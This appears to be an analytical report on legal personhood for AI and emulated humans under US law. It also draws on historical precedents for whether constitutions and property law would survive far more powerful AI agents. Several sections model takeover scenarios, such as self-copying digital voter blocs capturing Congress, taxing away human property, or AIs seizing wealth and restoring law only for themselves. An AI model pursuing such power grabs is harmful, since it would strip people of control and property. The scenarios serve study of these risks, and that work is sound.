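The law professor Lawrence Solum framed the American debate in his 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. He first considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else. The difficulties were mostly practical, such as how it would deal with unusual situations and who would pay if it mismanaged the fund. He thought insurance might solve the second problem.

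Solum then imagined an AI that claimed constitutional rights for its own sake. Opponents might say that it wasn't human, that it lacked something essential such as consciousness or a soul, or that its makers should own it. He thought none of these objections could settle the matter in advance. If AIs behaved like persons in everyday life, and cognitive science gave no reason to discount that behaviour, people would have good grounds for treating them as persons.

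The first half of that test has since become much easier to pass and much less informative, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Ann's emulation would do better on the second half, because it reproduces the causes of her behaviour as well as the behaviour.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should yet. He separates instrumental reasons for personhood, such as convenience in business, from inherent ones, which concern what an entity deserves. He rejects the comparison with companies because companies are groups of humans, and a court can ultimately trace their decisions to people. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs earn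 money, but the pedestrian could recover damages only if that car had savings.

Software doesn't need personhood to do business. Chesterman points out that American law already recognises deals made by electronic agents and treats those deals as acts of the people who use the software. Some scholars have proposed a model from Roman law, the *peculium*, under which a slave could do business for his master without being a legal person. That might suit a program with no interests of its own, but it would mean that Ann's emulation did business while somebody else owned her.

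In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose almost any rights for AI. They argue that the kind of personhood humans have requires one unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel pleasure and pain. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even conscious ones would lack this unity because they increasingly work as swarms. If it were conscious, an emulation that lived one continuous life would fit their description much better than a swarm, though copying it would weaken its case for personhood.

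Hoel and Aguirre also warn that AIs could acquire rights through company law. They report that Delaware is exploring a type of single-member company run entirely by an AI agent. The agent would in practice have a corporation's rights without any legislature voting to make it a person. Companies gained their own rights gradually in a similar way, and Delaware's idea could give AIs property rights long before any judge considers whether they are conscious. Hoel and Aguirre want humans to keep control of AI systems, AIs to be registered, and their decisions to be readable in court.

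### Current law on AI and personhood

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the best-known American case on the legal status of AI, did not decide who is a person. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) explains that the judges read the Copyright Act of 1976 as requiring a human author in the first instance, but didn't rule out copyright in all works made with AI.

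On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question later. Since the lower court's ruling interprets a statute, Congress could reverse it with another statute.

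Ann's emulation could argue that she is a human author in another form. But most copyrights last for the author's life plus 70 years, and the Constitution allows copyright only for "limited Times". If the emulation never died, the copyright in a novel Ann wrote at 40 might never expire, so Congress would have to choose a fixed term.

State legislatures have moved faster than the courts. The table gives the position of the measures as of the latest records from 2026.

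| State | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted 2022 | Government bodies may not recognise AI as a legal person |
| North Dakota | Enacted 2023 | Similar to Idaho |
| Utah | Enacted 2024, lawsuit pending in June 2026 | Similar to Idaho |
| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | "Person" in state law excludes AI, software, hardware and machines |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, no action listed after 21 April 2026 | Would deny AI personhood |
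| Ohio | In a House committee | Would deny AI personhood, marriage, property and company leadership |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Pending in June 2026 | Would deny personhood to a list of nonhuman things, including AI |
| Kentucky | Proposed for the 2027 session | Would establish that AI is not a person |

Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes the three oldest laws denying AI personhood, and FastDemocracy records Tennessee's. Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no final passage. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) describes the Ohio proposal, which would also prevent an AI from being held liable. LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that the Kentucky bill's sponsor wants to stop offenders from blaming an AI for their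 crimes.

Not all of this legislation is mainly about AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), a Washington legislator introduced his bill three months after voters in one city gave a river legal rights. The bill groups AI with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied their definitions from Utah. The Nonhuman Rights Project brought the lawsuit against Utah's law and argues that the legislature has intruded on the work of the courts.

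An emulated human could easily fall under laws that nobody wrote with her in mind. In Utah, Ann's emulation might argue that she isn't *artificial* intelligence, since her mind came from a human brain. That argument wouldn't help her in Tennessee, where the exclusion covers any "software program". The Tennessee sponsors were thinking of other cases. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions robots as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who tried to put an AI system into public office.

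State laws can't decide who is a person under the federal Constitution. If the Supreme Court held that Ann's emulation was a person under the Fourteenth Amendment, Tennessee would owe her due process whatever state law said. Until then, a state can refuse to let her own a house or sue in her own name. A state's definitions of a person may also be hard to reconcile. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that the states that have enacted laws against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people. Some supporters of embryo personhood rely on what an embryo may become, and the article notes that the same reasoning could apply to AI.

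The Regulatory Review found no expiry date or provision for scientific review in any of the measures it examined. It suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. This seems sensible, since it would keep companies from shifting blame onto their software today without deciding the status of minds that don't yet exist.

### Citizenship by birth, by copying or by statute

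The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to all persons "born or naturalized in the United States, and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". The latest major ruling on those words is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026). President Trump had ordered officials to stop treating children born in the country as citizens if their parents were there unlawfully or only temporarily. On 30 June the Court held that such children are citizens at birth. The dispute was over whether they were "subject to the jurisdiction" of the United States, so the Court had no reason to define "born".

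Some of the Court's reasoning would still help digital people. Chief Justice Roberts traced the rule to English law, under which a child born under the king's protection owed him allegiance, however brief the mother's visit. A mind on a server in Ohio is fully within American power by that standard. The Court also refused to add conditions about parents, partly because the clause doesn't contain words such as "mother" and "father". It criticised *Dred Scott* for reading an unwritten racial exclusion into the Constitution, and a lawyer for a digital person could call a biological requirement another unwritten exclusion.

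But the opinion's method weighs against applying the clause to digital people. Roberts read the clause in light of the common law its drafters knew, which concerned children. A court that asked what "born" meant in 1868 would be unlikely to include starting a program. The majority was also narrow. Five justices joined the opinion, and Just Security reports that most commentators counted the constitutional question as 5–4.

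Judges would also have a practical reason for caution. If starting a digital person counted as birth, every copy started on American soil would immediately be a citizen. Congress couldn't change this by statute because, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained, the drafters of the Fourteenth Amendment wanted to put citizenship beyond the legislature's power.

If a court agrees that Ann's emulation is Ann, the emulation is still a citizen because Ann was born in Ohio. Under *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), Congress cannot take away her citizenship without her consent. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a digital child or to an AI that was never human.

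Congress could make emulations citizens by naturalising them, as it has done for whole groups before. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a Native American born into a tribe wasn't a citizen by birth, and in 1924 Congress made all Native Americans born in the country citizens by ordinary statute. With other AIs, a court might first ask whether they are persons, because the Fourteenth Amendment refers to *persons* naturalised in the United States.

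### Slavery and servitude

The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States. It applies to private owners as well as governments, so it could protect Ann's emulation from the company that runs her. Its text does not limit the ban to "persons". In 2011 the campaign group PETA relied on this when it sued SeaWorld on behalf of five captive orcas. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2012, finding that slavery and servitude had always referred to the treatment of persons.

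Ann's emulation has a much better claim than an orca. She was a free woman before the scan, and the company now owns the hardware she needs to live. Before she died, she may have signed a contract promising fifty years of work. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that effectively made it a crime to leave a job while owing the employer money. If the emulation counts as a person, neither the company nor the state could force her to work out the contract. But a right to quit would be of little use if the company could then switch her off, so she would also need a right to move to another server.

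The Thirteenth Amendment is harder to apply to a mind designed to enjoy its work. Such a mind may not be in *involuntary* servitude, because nobody has to force it to work. But the amendment also bans slavery, and a contented slave was still somebody's property. If the designed mind is a person, the amendment should therefore prevent anyone from owning it, though it could still choose to work for its maker.

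Congress may pass laws to enforce the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery. In *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968), the Supreme Court gave Congress considerable freedom to decide what counts as a remnant of slavery, so a statute against owning emulated humans would have a firmer constitutional basis than most of the new laws that digital people would need. But the amendment allows forced labour as punishment for a crime, which is dangerous because a state might be tempted to run a convicted emulation at a thousand times human speed.

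### A vote at eighteen

Digital people who became citizens wouldn't automatically get the vote. In *Minor v. Happersett* (1875), the Supreme Court agreed that women were citizens but still allowed Missouri to keep them from voting. States could do this until the Nineteenth Amendment. The Constitution now forbids states to deny citizens the vote because of race or sex, or because of age if they are at least 18, and it bans poll taxes in federal elections, but none of these protections would stop a state from denying citizens the vote because they run on computers.

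An emulated citizen would have to rely on equal protection. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has scrutinised laws that keep otherwise qualified residents from voting. Ann's emulation would have a strong case if there were only one of her, since the state would be disenfranchising a woman who had voted for four decades. The state's best defence would be that digital voters can copy themselves, which is a more serious reason than the prejudices behind earlier exclusions.

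If an emulation of Ann is legally Ann, she is 60 and can vote at the next election. If she is a new person, she must wait 18 years. If she ran a thousand times faster than a human, she would experience 18 years in less than a week, but courts would almost certainly count calendar years. The same question would arise for an emulation of a president who had served two terms. If he is the same person, the Twenty-second Amendment bars him from being elected again. If he is a new person, he must wait 35 years to be old enough for the office.

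The Twenty-sixth Amendment protects voters who are 18 or older, but states may let younger citizens vote. A state could therefore give newly started digital citizens the vote without anyone else's agreement. Anyone who may vote for the larger house of a state's legislature may also vote for its members of Congress, so one state's decision would affect the whole country. A 1996 federal law would still make it a crime for digital people who weren't citizens to vote in federal elections.

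### Searching a stored mind

The Fourth Amendment protects the right of "the people" to be secure in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. If Ann's emulation is one of the people, the file that stores her mind is presumably her person, and officers should need a warrant to open it. If she isn't, the file belongs to the company. Officers could serve a warrant on the company, or the company could hand her over voluntarily.

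Even if a digital person has rights, existing precedent would leave a gap in her Fourth Amendment protection. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people generally lose that protection for information they give to a third party such as a bank, and a digital person would give her entire mind to a server company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court limited that rule and required a warrant for records showing where someone's phone had been over a long period. A mind reveals far more than a phone's movements, so *Carpenter* gives judges a good basis for protecting it without a constitutional amendment.

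The Fifth Amendment also protects people from having to testify against themselves in criminal cases. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that police could take a suspect's blood because blood isn't testimony. A prosecutor might argue that a copy of a suspect's memory is physical evidence too. Accepting that argument would make the protection meaningless for digital people. Judges would probably see this, but they would have to extend the old cases to prevent it.

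If Ann's emulation is paused, her stored file has no thoughts, but it is all that is left of her. A court could treat it like a patient under anaesthetic, who keeps her rights while unconscious. That reasoning would be harder to extend to a thousand backups, each of which could become a separate person if someone started it. Because the Fourth Amendment restrains only government, it would take a statute to stop the server company from reading her mind for its own purposes.

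### A hundred million new residents

The Fourteenth Amendment allots House seats by "the whole number of persons in each State". The count includes children and noncitizens, so it would include digital people as soon as they were persons, even if they couldn't vote. Suppose 100 million of them live on servers in a state of 5 million, and the national population was about 331 million before they arrived. The state would then have 105 million of the country's 431 million residents, and its share of the 435 House seats would rise from about 7 to about 106.

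The other states would share 329 seats among 326 million people, or one seat for every 990,000. If the digital residents couldn't vote, the state's 5 million biological residents would elect all 106 of its members, or one for every 47,000. Slave states gained seats in the same way, by counting enslaved people who weren't allowed to vote. Companies that wanted political influence would then have a reason to run large numbers of digital people in a small state.

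If a state's digital residents could vote, their representatives might become the largest bloc in the House. The state would still have only two senators and one vote on amendments, the same as Wyoming. Congress usually proposes amendments by a two-thirds vote in both houses, but two thirds of the state legislatures, now 34, can instead require it to call a convention to propose them. In either case, three quarters of the states, now 38, must ratify an amendment.

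The result is very different if the digital residents spread out. The 38 smallest states had about 134 million residents in the 2020 census, roughly 104 million of them adults. Not all adults vote, so 100 million digital voters spread across those states in proportion to population could win every one. The table uses simple proportions and assumes that the digital voters vote as a bloc.

| Where the 100 million live | House seats in those states | Senators | Presidential electors | Votes to ratify |
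|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state of 5 million | 106 | 2 | 108 | 1 |
| The 38 smallest states | 236 | 76 | 312 | 38 |
| Needed for a majority or to ratify | 218 | 51 | 270 | 38 |

In the spread-out case, the bloc would control Congress and the presidency. It would fall short of the 290 House votes needed to propose an amendment, but the states it controlled could call for a convention. Whether humans kept their property would then depend on how the bloc voted. The Constitution wouldn't stop digital voters from moving, because citizens may settle in any state, and since *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972) states can't make new residents wait a year to vote.

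Digital people would need far less support to block an amendment than to pass one, since 13 states can block it. The 13 smallest states had about 15 million residents in 2020, so about 15 million digital voters spread across those states could block an amendment limiting their numbers or their votes.

They could also take much of what humans own without amending the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not for money it collects in taxes. A bloc with a majority in Congress and a sympathetic president could raise taxes on rents and dividends as far as it liked. The digital state's 106 House members would need 112 allies there and a majority in the Senate, so they would probably have to compromise. A federal tax on land would be harder for them, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide such a tax among the states by population,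 and the digital state would have to raise about 24 per cent of it.

The 5 million humans in that state would be in the most danger, because they would be outnumbered twenty to one in state elections and states can tax land without dividing the tax by population. An annual 10 per cent tax on the value of all land would cost a farming family the full value of its farm in ten years. The tax would apply equally to digital landowners, but few of them would need a farm.

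The fear that AI citizens would lawfully vote away human property is therefore partly justified. The Senate and the ratification rule would stop digital voters from amending the Constitution by numbers alone, but only while their servers are concentrated in a few states. Neither safeguard prevents heavy taxation. The fear also rests on the assumption that 100 million digital minds would want the same thing. That is more plausible for copies of one AI than for emulations of individual people, who would have families, old political loyalties, and perhaps property of their own.

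### What would need an amendment

Courts could settle many questions about digital people by interpreting the existing Constitution. They could hold that an emulation of a citizen is a person and keeps her citizenship, that nobody may own her, and that police need a warrant to read her mind. Each ruling would extend an existing line of cases. But judges could later reverse these rulings, and a litigant who was never human would find them much harder to win.

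Congress could do more by statute. It could naturalise digital people, ban their sale, restrict what server owners may read and fix the length of copyrights for authors who don't die. It could also decide where a digital person lives for the census, for example at the address of her server or at her last biological home. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed officials to count federal employees stationed abroad as residents of their home states, so the government has some freedom in assigning residence. In the example above, the choice of rule could shift millions of residents from one state to another even if no servers moved.

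Once courts had recognised digital people as persons, Congress probably couldn't exclude them from the census count used to apportion House seats. The Fourteenth Amendment requires counting "the whole number of persons in each State", which leaves little room for such an exclusion, so one safe from legal challenge would require a constitutional amendment. In 2020 President Trump tried to exclude immigrants who were in the country unlawfully, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge as premature without deciding whether he could.

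An amendment would also be the only safe way to require every state to give the copies of one citizen a single shared vote, or to replace federal judges' life tenure with fixed terms. Changing the states' equal representation in the Senate would be even harder, because Article V forbids it without the consent of every state whose share of seats would shrink.

The Twenty-sixth Amendment was ratified in 1971 only about 100 days after Congress proposed it, because nearly everyone agreed on it. In that time, a digital population that doubled every week would double 14 times, growing from 1,000 to more than 16 million. That is more than the number of people living in the 13 smallest states, and 13 states are enough to block an amendment. An amendment proposed when there were few digital people could therefore fail because of their votes.

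## What history shows about the survival of constitutions and legal orders

Most countries have replaced their constitution at least once, though the United States still uses the one written in 1787. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), which covers independent states since 1789, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half of all constitutions last more than 19 years. Later writers often call this the average, though the book's description makes it a median. Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he calculated that most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead by then.

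### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 constitutions, 192 of them still in force. Averaging only the finished lifespans would have left out the longest-lived constitutions, so they used a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They found a mean lifespan of 17 years. About 7 per cent of constitutions ended in less than two years, and only a fifth to a quarter lasted 50 years.

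Rich democracies replace their constitutions much less often. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, found that constitutions lasted an average of 43 years in Western Europe and North America, against 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. None of the 25 countries in the first group has adopted a new constitution this century.

Old constitutions also seem safer than young ones. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) lists 14 that had reached 100 years. By 2014 four of these had ended, in Sweden, Liberia, Switzerland and Colombia. Together the 14 had spent about 790 years in force after reaching 100, so they ended at a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate the US Constitution has a 78 per cent chance of lasting another 50 years. The chance would be 16 per cent for a constitution with a constant yearly risk of ending, set to match the 19-year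 median lifespan. If Argentina's break from 1966 to 1983 counts as a fifth ending, the 78 per cent falls to 73. Four or five endings are too few for a precise estimate, and none of those 790 years included transformative AI.

These figures also measure only whether the text stays in force. Chile still has the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship commissioned in 1980, with many amendments, though the dictatorship ended in 1990. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions by 2007, mostly under authoritarian governments, so its constitution changed far more than its politics. A new constitution also usually keeps much of the old text. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced.

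Elkins and colleagues explain why some constitutions last by considering a president who wants more power than the constitution allows. She can accept the limit, change the constitution lawfully or discard it. She is more likely to discard it if lawful change is difficult and nobody will punish her. A written text makes punishment more likely because it helps people agree on what counts as a violation, so each person can expect others to join in resisting it.

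Their data fit this account fairly well. Constitutions that were much easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for those that were much harder to amend. Where courts could review laws, the risk of replacement was roughly 40 per cent lower. A coup more than doubled the risk, but over half of constitutions survived even major shocks. Stability may itself explain part of the link between easy amendment and survival, since people in a stable country probably find it easier to agree on amendments.

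Elkins and colleagues also suggest that a rigid constitution may work well while technology changes slowly but badly when it changes fast. They didn't test this, but it is the part of their theory that matters most for AI. Their theory relies on citizens and officials being able to punish a president who violates the constitution. If they could no longer do so because AIs did all the work and held all the weapons, the constitution would lose that protection.

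### Why the American text has lasted

Ginsburg and Melton find that constitutions tend to last longer when many people take part in making them and in politics afterwards, when the text is detailed, and when it is easy to change. The US Constitution has lasted even though it does badly on all three. They compare it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 and smoked until she was 117, and advise other countries not to copy it.

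Norway's constitution of 1814 has had 316 amendments, passed in 67 different years. They gradually turned a monarchy into a democracy and extended the vote from property holders and officials to all adults. The United States has managed with 27 amendments because judges have done much of the updating. The states haven't ratified any amendment proposed after 1971, so a rapid change in society would probably leave even more to the judges.

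Detail may help a constitution survive, but it can also go out of date. Eleven of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution dealt with railways and telegraphs. An amendment on servers and brain scans could become outdated as quickly.

Americans still disagree about whether the constitution of 1789 survived the Civil War. The victors abolished slavery, made everyone born in the country a citizen and gave the federal government power over how states treated their own people. In a speech for the bicentenary, the Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall (1987) said, "While the Union survived the Civil War, the Constitution did not." Congress also refused to seat representatives from the states that had seceded until those states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, so the amendment was adopted partly by force.

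The New Deal of the 1930s changed the Constitution's meaning almost as much without changing its words. In 1918 the Supreme Court had struck down a federal ban on shipping goods made with child labour across state lines, because it thought manufacturing was a matter for each state. It overruled that decision in 1941. A year later it let the government penalise an Ohio farmer for growing too much wheat, even though he meant to use the extra on his own farm. The clause that lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States" did not change during this period. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Why Constitutionalism Is Much More Than the Constitution* (2014) summarises the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's view that the Civil War period and the New Deal each created a new constitutional order.

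The history of voting rights in the United States is a more troubling precedent. Since 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment has forbidden states to deny citizens the vote because of race. Yet in 1964 fewer than 7 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered, because local officials used tests, taxes and threats to keep them away and the federal government mostly let them. For decades, Congress and the courts kept operating but failed to protect the people the amendment was written for. This is strong evidence that institutions can survive without serving people. But registration rose quickly once the federal government enforced the law, reaching roughly 60 per cent within about two years of the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

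American history also offers some reassurance that digital people could fit existing norms. The Nineteenth Amendment roughly doubled the number of potential voters in 1920, and the constitutional system absorbed them without trouble. But these women already lived in every state, held much the same range of opinions as men, and could not rapidly multiply. The precedent is therefore a good guide to how the system would handle a fixed population of emulated Americans, but not one that grows by copying.

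### The industrial revolution as a test

The industrial revolution is the closest precedent for transformative AI, which by definition would change society at least as much. Some legal orders of 1780 are still easy to recognise today.

| Legal order in 1780 | What changed or ended it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Parliament widened the vote in steps from 1832 | Crown, Parliament and common law |
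| Massachusetts | More than 100 amendments | Its constitution of 1780 |
| France | Revolution from 1789 | Some private law, through Napoleon's code |
| Poland-Lithuania | Neighbours had divided it up by 1795 | None of its offices |
| Holy Roman Empire | Defeat by Napoleon, 1806 | None of its offices |
| Tokugawa Japan | Civil war, 1868 | The emperor |
| Qing China | Revolution, 1911–12 | None of its offices |

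Industrialisation did not bring down most of these states. The French monarchy, Poland-Lithuania and the Holy Roman Empire all fell before they had much industry. Britain, which industrialised first, kept its institutions, while Japan and China came under pressure from foreigners who already had steamships and modern guns. Industrialisation seems to have threatened a country's legal order less when it happened at home than when it happened abroad.

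Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar lesson from China, whose relative influence shrank greatly between 1500 and 1900. He thinks the same could happen to America within decades if voters or regulators drive AI companies abroad. The Constitution could then remain in force at home while the most powerful AIs operated under some other law.

Property law survived industrialisation, but governments changed what people could own. In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire and set aside £20 million for the owners, but nothing for the people they had enslaved. The United States freed about four million people, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbids any payment to their former owners. Slaves had been among the most valuable property in the country. Americans still trusted deeds to land and shares in railways after the Civil War, so a society can cancel one kind of property without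 destroying confidence in the rest. That weakens the claim that taking everything from one group would frighten every other owner, though slaveholders lost their property only after a very destructive war.

Courts adapted contract law to industry fairly easily. In 1854 an English court decided whether a carrier that delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late should pay for the profits the mill lost while idle, and English and American judges still use the rule from that case. But until 1875 an English worker who left a job early could go to prison, while an employer who broke the same contract could only be sued for money. Parliament ended this eight years after it gave many working men in the towns the vote.

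Before 1832, roughly one man in ten could vote in England and Wales. By 1928, every adult man and woman could. During that time, factories and armies needed more and more people, and the large extension of the vote in 1918 came after four years of war in which the state had needed almost everyone. This history is fairly good evidence that people keep old law through great economic change because they find it useful. But it also fits the account of gradual disempowerment, since ordinary people gained political power while their work became more valuable to the state, and AI would make it less valuable.

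### Law that passed from one people to another

Law can outlive the people who made it. The emperor Justinian had lawyers compile Roman law in the sixth century, after the western empire had collapsed. Scholars in Italy began to study the most important part of it again in the late eleventh century, and students from all over Europe came to Bologna to learn it. In 1495 the Holy Roman Empire founded a high court and required half of its judges to have legal training, which then meant Roman law. Parts of Germany used Roman rules until the civil code of 1900.

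The Germans adopted Roman law voluntarily. They had many local customs and few trained lawyers, and the Roman texts offered worked-out answers on sales, debts and inheritance. This is the best historical support for the idea that powerful newcomers might keep existing law because writing their own would be more trouble. But the Germans took on no obligations to Romans by adopting their rules. A Roman family's title to a villa on the Rhine had no legal force in 1495, however closely the court followed Roman property law. AIs could likewise keep human contract law for centuries and use it only among themselves.

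Japan adopted foreign law under pressure. Treaties it signed in 1858 let Western consuls try their own citizens on Japanese soil, and Western governments wouldn't give up this privilege until Japan had courts and codes they recognised. Japan introduced a criminal code on the French model in 1882, a constitution in 1889 and a civil code in 1898. The consular courts closed in 1899. The government had postponed an earlier civil code, partly because critics thought it would destroy the traditional family, and the final version kept the legal authority of the head of the household, which lasted until after the Second World War.

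Humans dealing with far stronger AIs would be in Japan's position. The Japanese case suggests that the weaker side can win equal treatment by adopting law that the stronger side trusts, and can keep some of its own customs. It gives little reason to expect the stronger side to adopt the weaker side's law. Japan also had an army, a government and a growing economy to bargain with, and within a few years it defeated a European empire.

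### When strong societies met weak ones

People who expect AIs to rob humans often point to colonial conquest. Assadi thinks they exaggerate how much the conquerors took. He says the British Raj didn't confiscate all the property in India, and that some royal families kept their lands until 1948.

Events in India mostly support Assadi's theory. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. Some of those who lost out joined the rebellion of 1857, and in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect her treaties with the remaining princes. Hundreds of princely states lasted until independence. The British had learned that taking from one prince alarmed the others, much as the theory predicts. But they also needed the princes, because the few British officials in India depended on Indian soldiers, taxpayers and local rulers to govern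 the country. The princes lost their last privileges in 1971, when independent India's parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments it had guaranteed them.

The Cherokee had much less protection. According to Assadi, Jefferson wanted them to give up hunting for modern farming because they would then need far less land, and the United States could easily take most of it without harming them. He thinks Andrew Jackson instead decided to expel them because of racism and a shortage of police to keep settlers out. He also argues the policy was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were expensive.

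The Cherokee had done almost everything a defender of property rights could have advised. They farmed, traded, published a newspaper and adopted a written constitution in 1827. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to its citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty that most of the Cherokee rejected, and the Senate ratified it with exactly the number of votes it needed. Soldiers then drove out about 16,000 people, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

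The United States may have suffered for this later, as Assadi argues, but the people who gained the land did not. White owners in Georgia didn't fear for their own farms, because everyone could see who was Cherokee. The case is strong evidence that an obvious dividing line between groups is dangerous, and it shows how little a court can do when the powerful won't obey it.

Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything was rational for the conquerors. He says that negotiation was impossible because Aboriginal Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, and that the survivors gradually died out, but both claims are doubtful. By the early 1830s a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, had persuaded the remaining groups to stop fighting and move to an island. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, stating that they had given up their country freely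 after an agreement with the governor. Negotiation was evidently possible, though the colonists broke the agreement once they had the land. Most of the exiles did die, many from disease, but thousands of Tasmanians today have Aboriginal Tasmanian ancestors.

Assadi attributes the differences between these cases to the size of the gap between the societies. He concludes that AIs would be most dangerous if a separate and very powerful AI society met humans suddenly, and least dangerous if many kinds of AI developed inside mixed organisations. Whether the colonists needed the local people explains the pattern at least as well. The British wanted taxes and soldiers from India, so they left most Indians in place. In Georgia and Tasmania the colonists wanted land and had slaves or convicts to work it, so they had little use for the people who lived there. If AIs wanted land and energy but not human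 labour, Georgia and Tasmania would be the closer comparisons. Colonial history therefore fairly strongly supports the view that far stronger agents would set the law aside if they didn't need the people it protects.

The Bolsheviks tried to abolish property. Between 1918 and 1921 they nationalised industry without compensation, seized crops from peasants and banned private trade, and in their 1919 programme they looked forward to the end of money. By 1921 factories were producing only a small fraction of what they had before the First World War. Assadi attributes this collapse to the attack on property, though the world war and a civil war would have done great damage anyway. Lenin gave way that year and let peasants sell their surplus. In 1922 the government issued a civil code that borrowed from Western European codes and from a draft prepared under the tsar.

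This is decent evidence that a complex economy needs some form of property, and that even opponents of property will bring it back. But the former owners got almost nothing from the reversal. Most of the people who could trade in 1922 had not owned the factories in 1917, and Stalin eliminated most private business again within about ten years. Similarly, AIs that seized human wealth might find they needed property law, but restore it for everyone except humans.

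### How long privilege outlasts wealth

A commenter on Patel's essay cited the European aristocracy as a group that lost its economic power and then its political power. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain, and their hereditary peers could reject any bill in the House of Lords. Around 1880 cheap grain from America began to push down rents, while fortunes from industry and finance overtook those from land.

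| Year | What hereditary peers lost | Years after 1880 |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | The power to block most bills for good | 31 |
| 1949 | The power to delay most bills for more than about a year | 69 |
| 1958 | Their near-monopoly on seats, as governments began to appoint life peers | 78 |
| 1999 | All but 92 of about 750 seats | 119 |
| 2026 | Their remaining seats | 146 |

The peers lost their veto within about 30 years because they overreached. In 1909 they rejected a budget that taxed land, and the government won two elections over the issue. King George V agreed to create hundreds of new peers to outvote the opposition if the Lords refused to give way. A digital voter who copied herself would also be adding voters to win a vote.

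A 1999 deal let 92 hereditary peers keep their seats in the House of Lords. It was supposed to be temporary but lasted more than a quarter of a century, as Cowan (2026) notes in *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time*. The peers resisted again at the end, and the government let some of them stay by making them life peers, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*. Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026) dates the end of the hereditary right to 29 April 2026.

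If humans living off their savings in an AI economy fared as Britain's hereditary peers did, their future would be fairly gentle. The peers lost power by lawful steps, nobody took their houses, and some of their families are still very rich. But their seats in Parliament were a poor guide to their power. Dukes still voted in the House of Lords in 1950, decades after it had lost the ability to stop an elected government.

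Privileges can also disappear quickly. Japan's samurai received hereditary stipends for serving as warriors. The government introduced conscription in 1873, so it no longer needed them as a separate class of soldiers, and in 1876 it forced them to exchange their stipends for bonds that paid most of them much less. Some rebelled in 1877, and a largely conscript army defeated them. The samurai are a closer parallel than the peers to workers who lose their jobs to AI, because the state had a direct substitute for the samurai's military service.

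Monarchs kept their thrones by giving up power. Ginsburg and Melton cite research which found that of 32 constitutional monarchies, only the 14 whose kings had yielded to parliament survive. Together, these cases offer moderate support for the view that institutions would survive but stop serving the people they once served. The support is not stronger because kings and nobles lost power to a wider public that had good reason to want it, whereas under AI the wider public would lose power too.

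### Where the comparison fails

An argument for continuity based on the American and Norwegian constitutions suffers from survivorship bias. According to Ginsburg and Melton, independent states wrote 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814, and only those two survive. Books and lawyers keep the memory of Roman law alive, but few people have heard of the customary laws it displaced. Selective memory can also favour pessimists, since people remember a massacre more readily than centuries of trade between two peoples.

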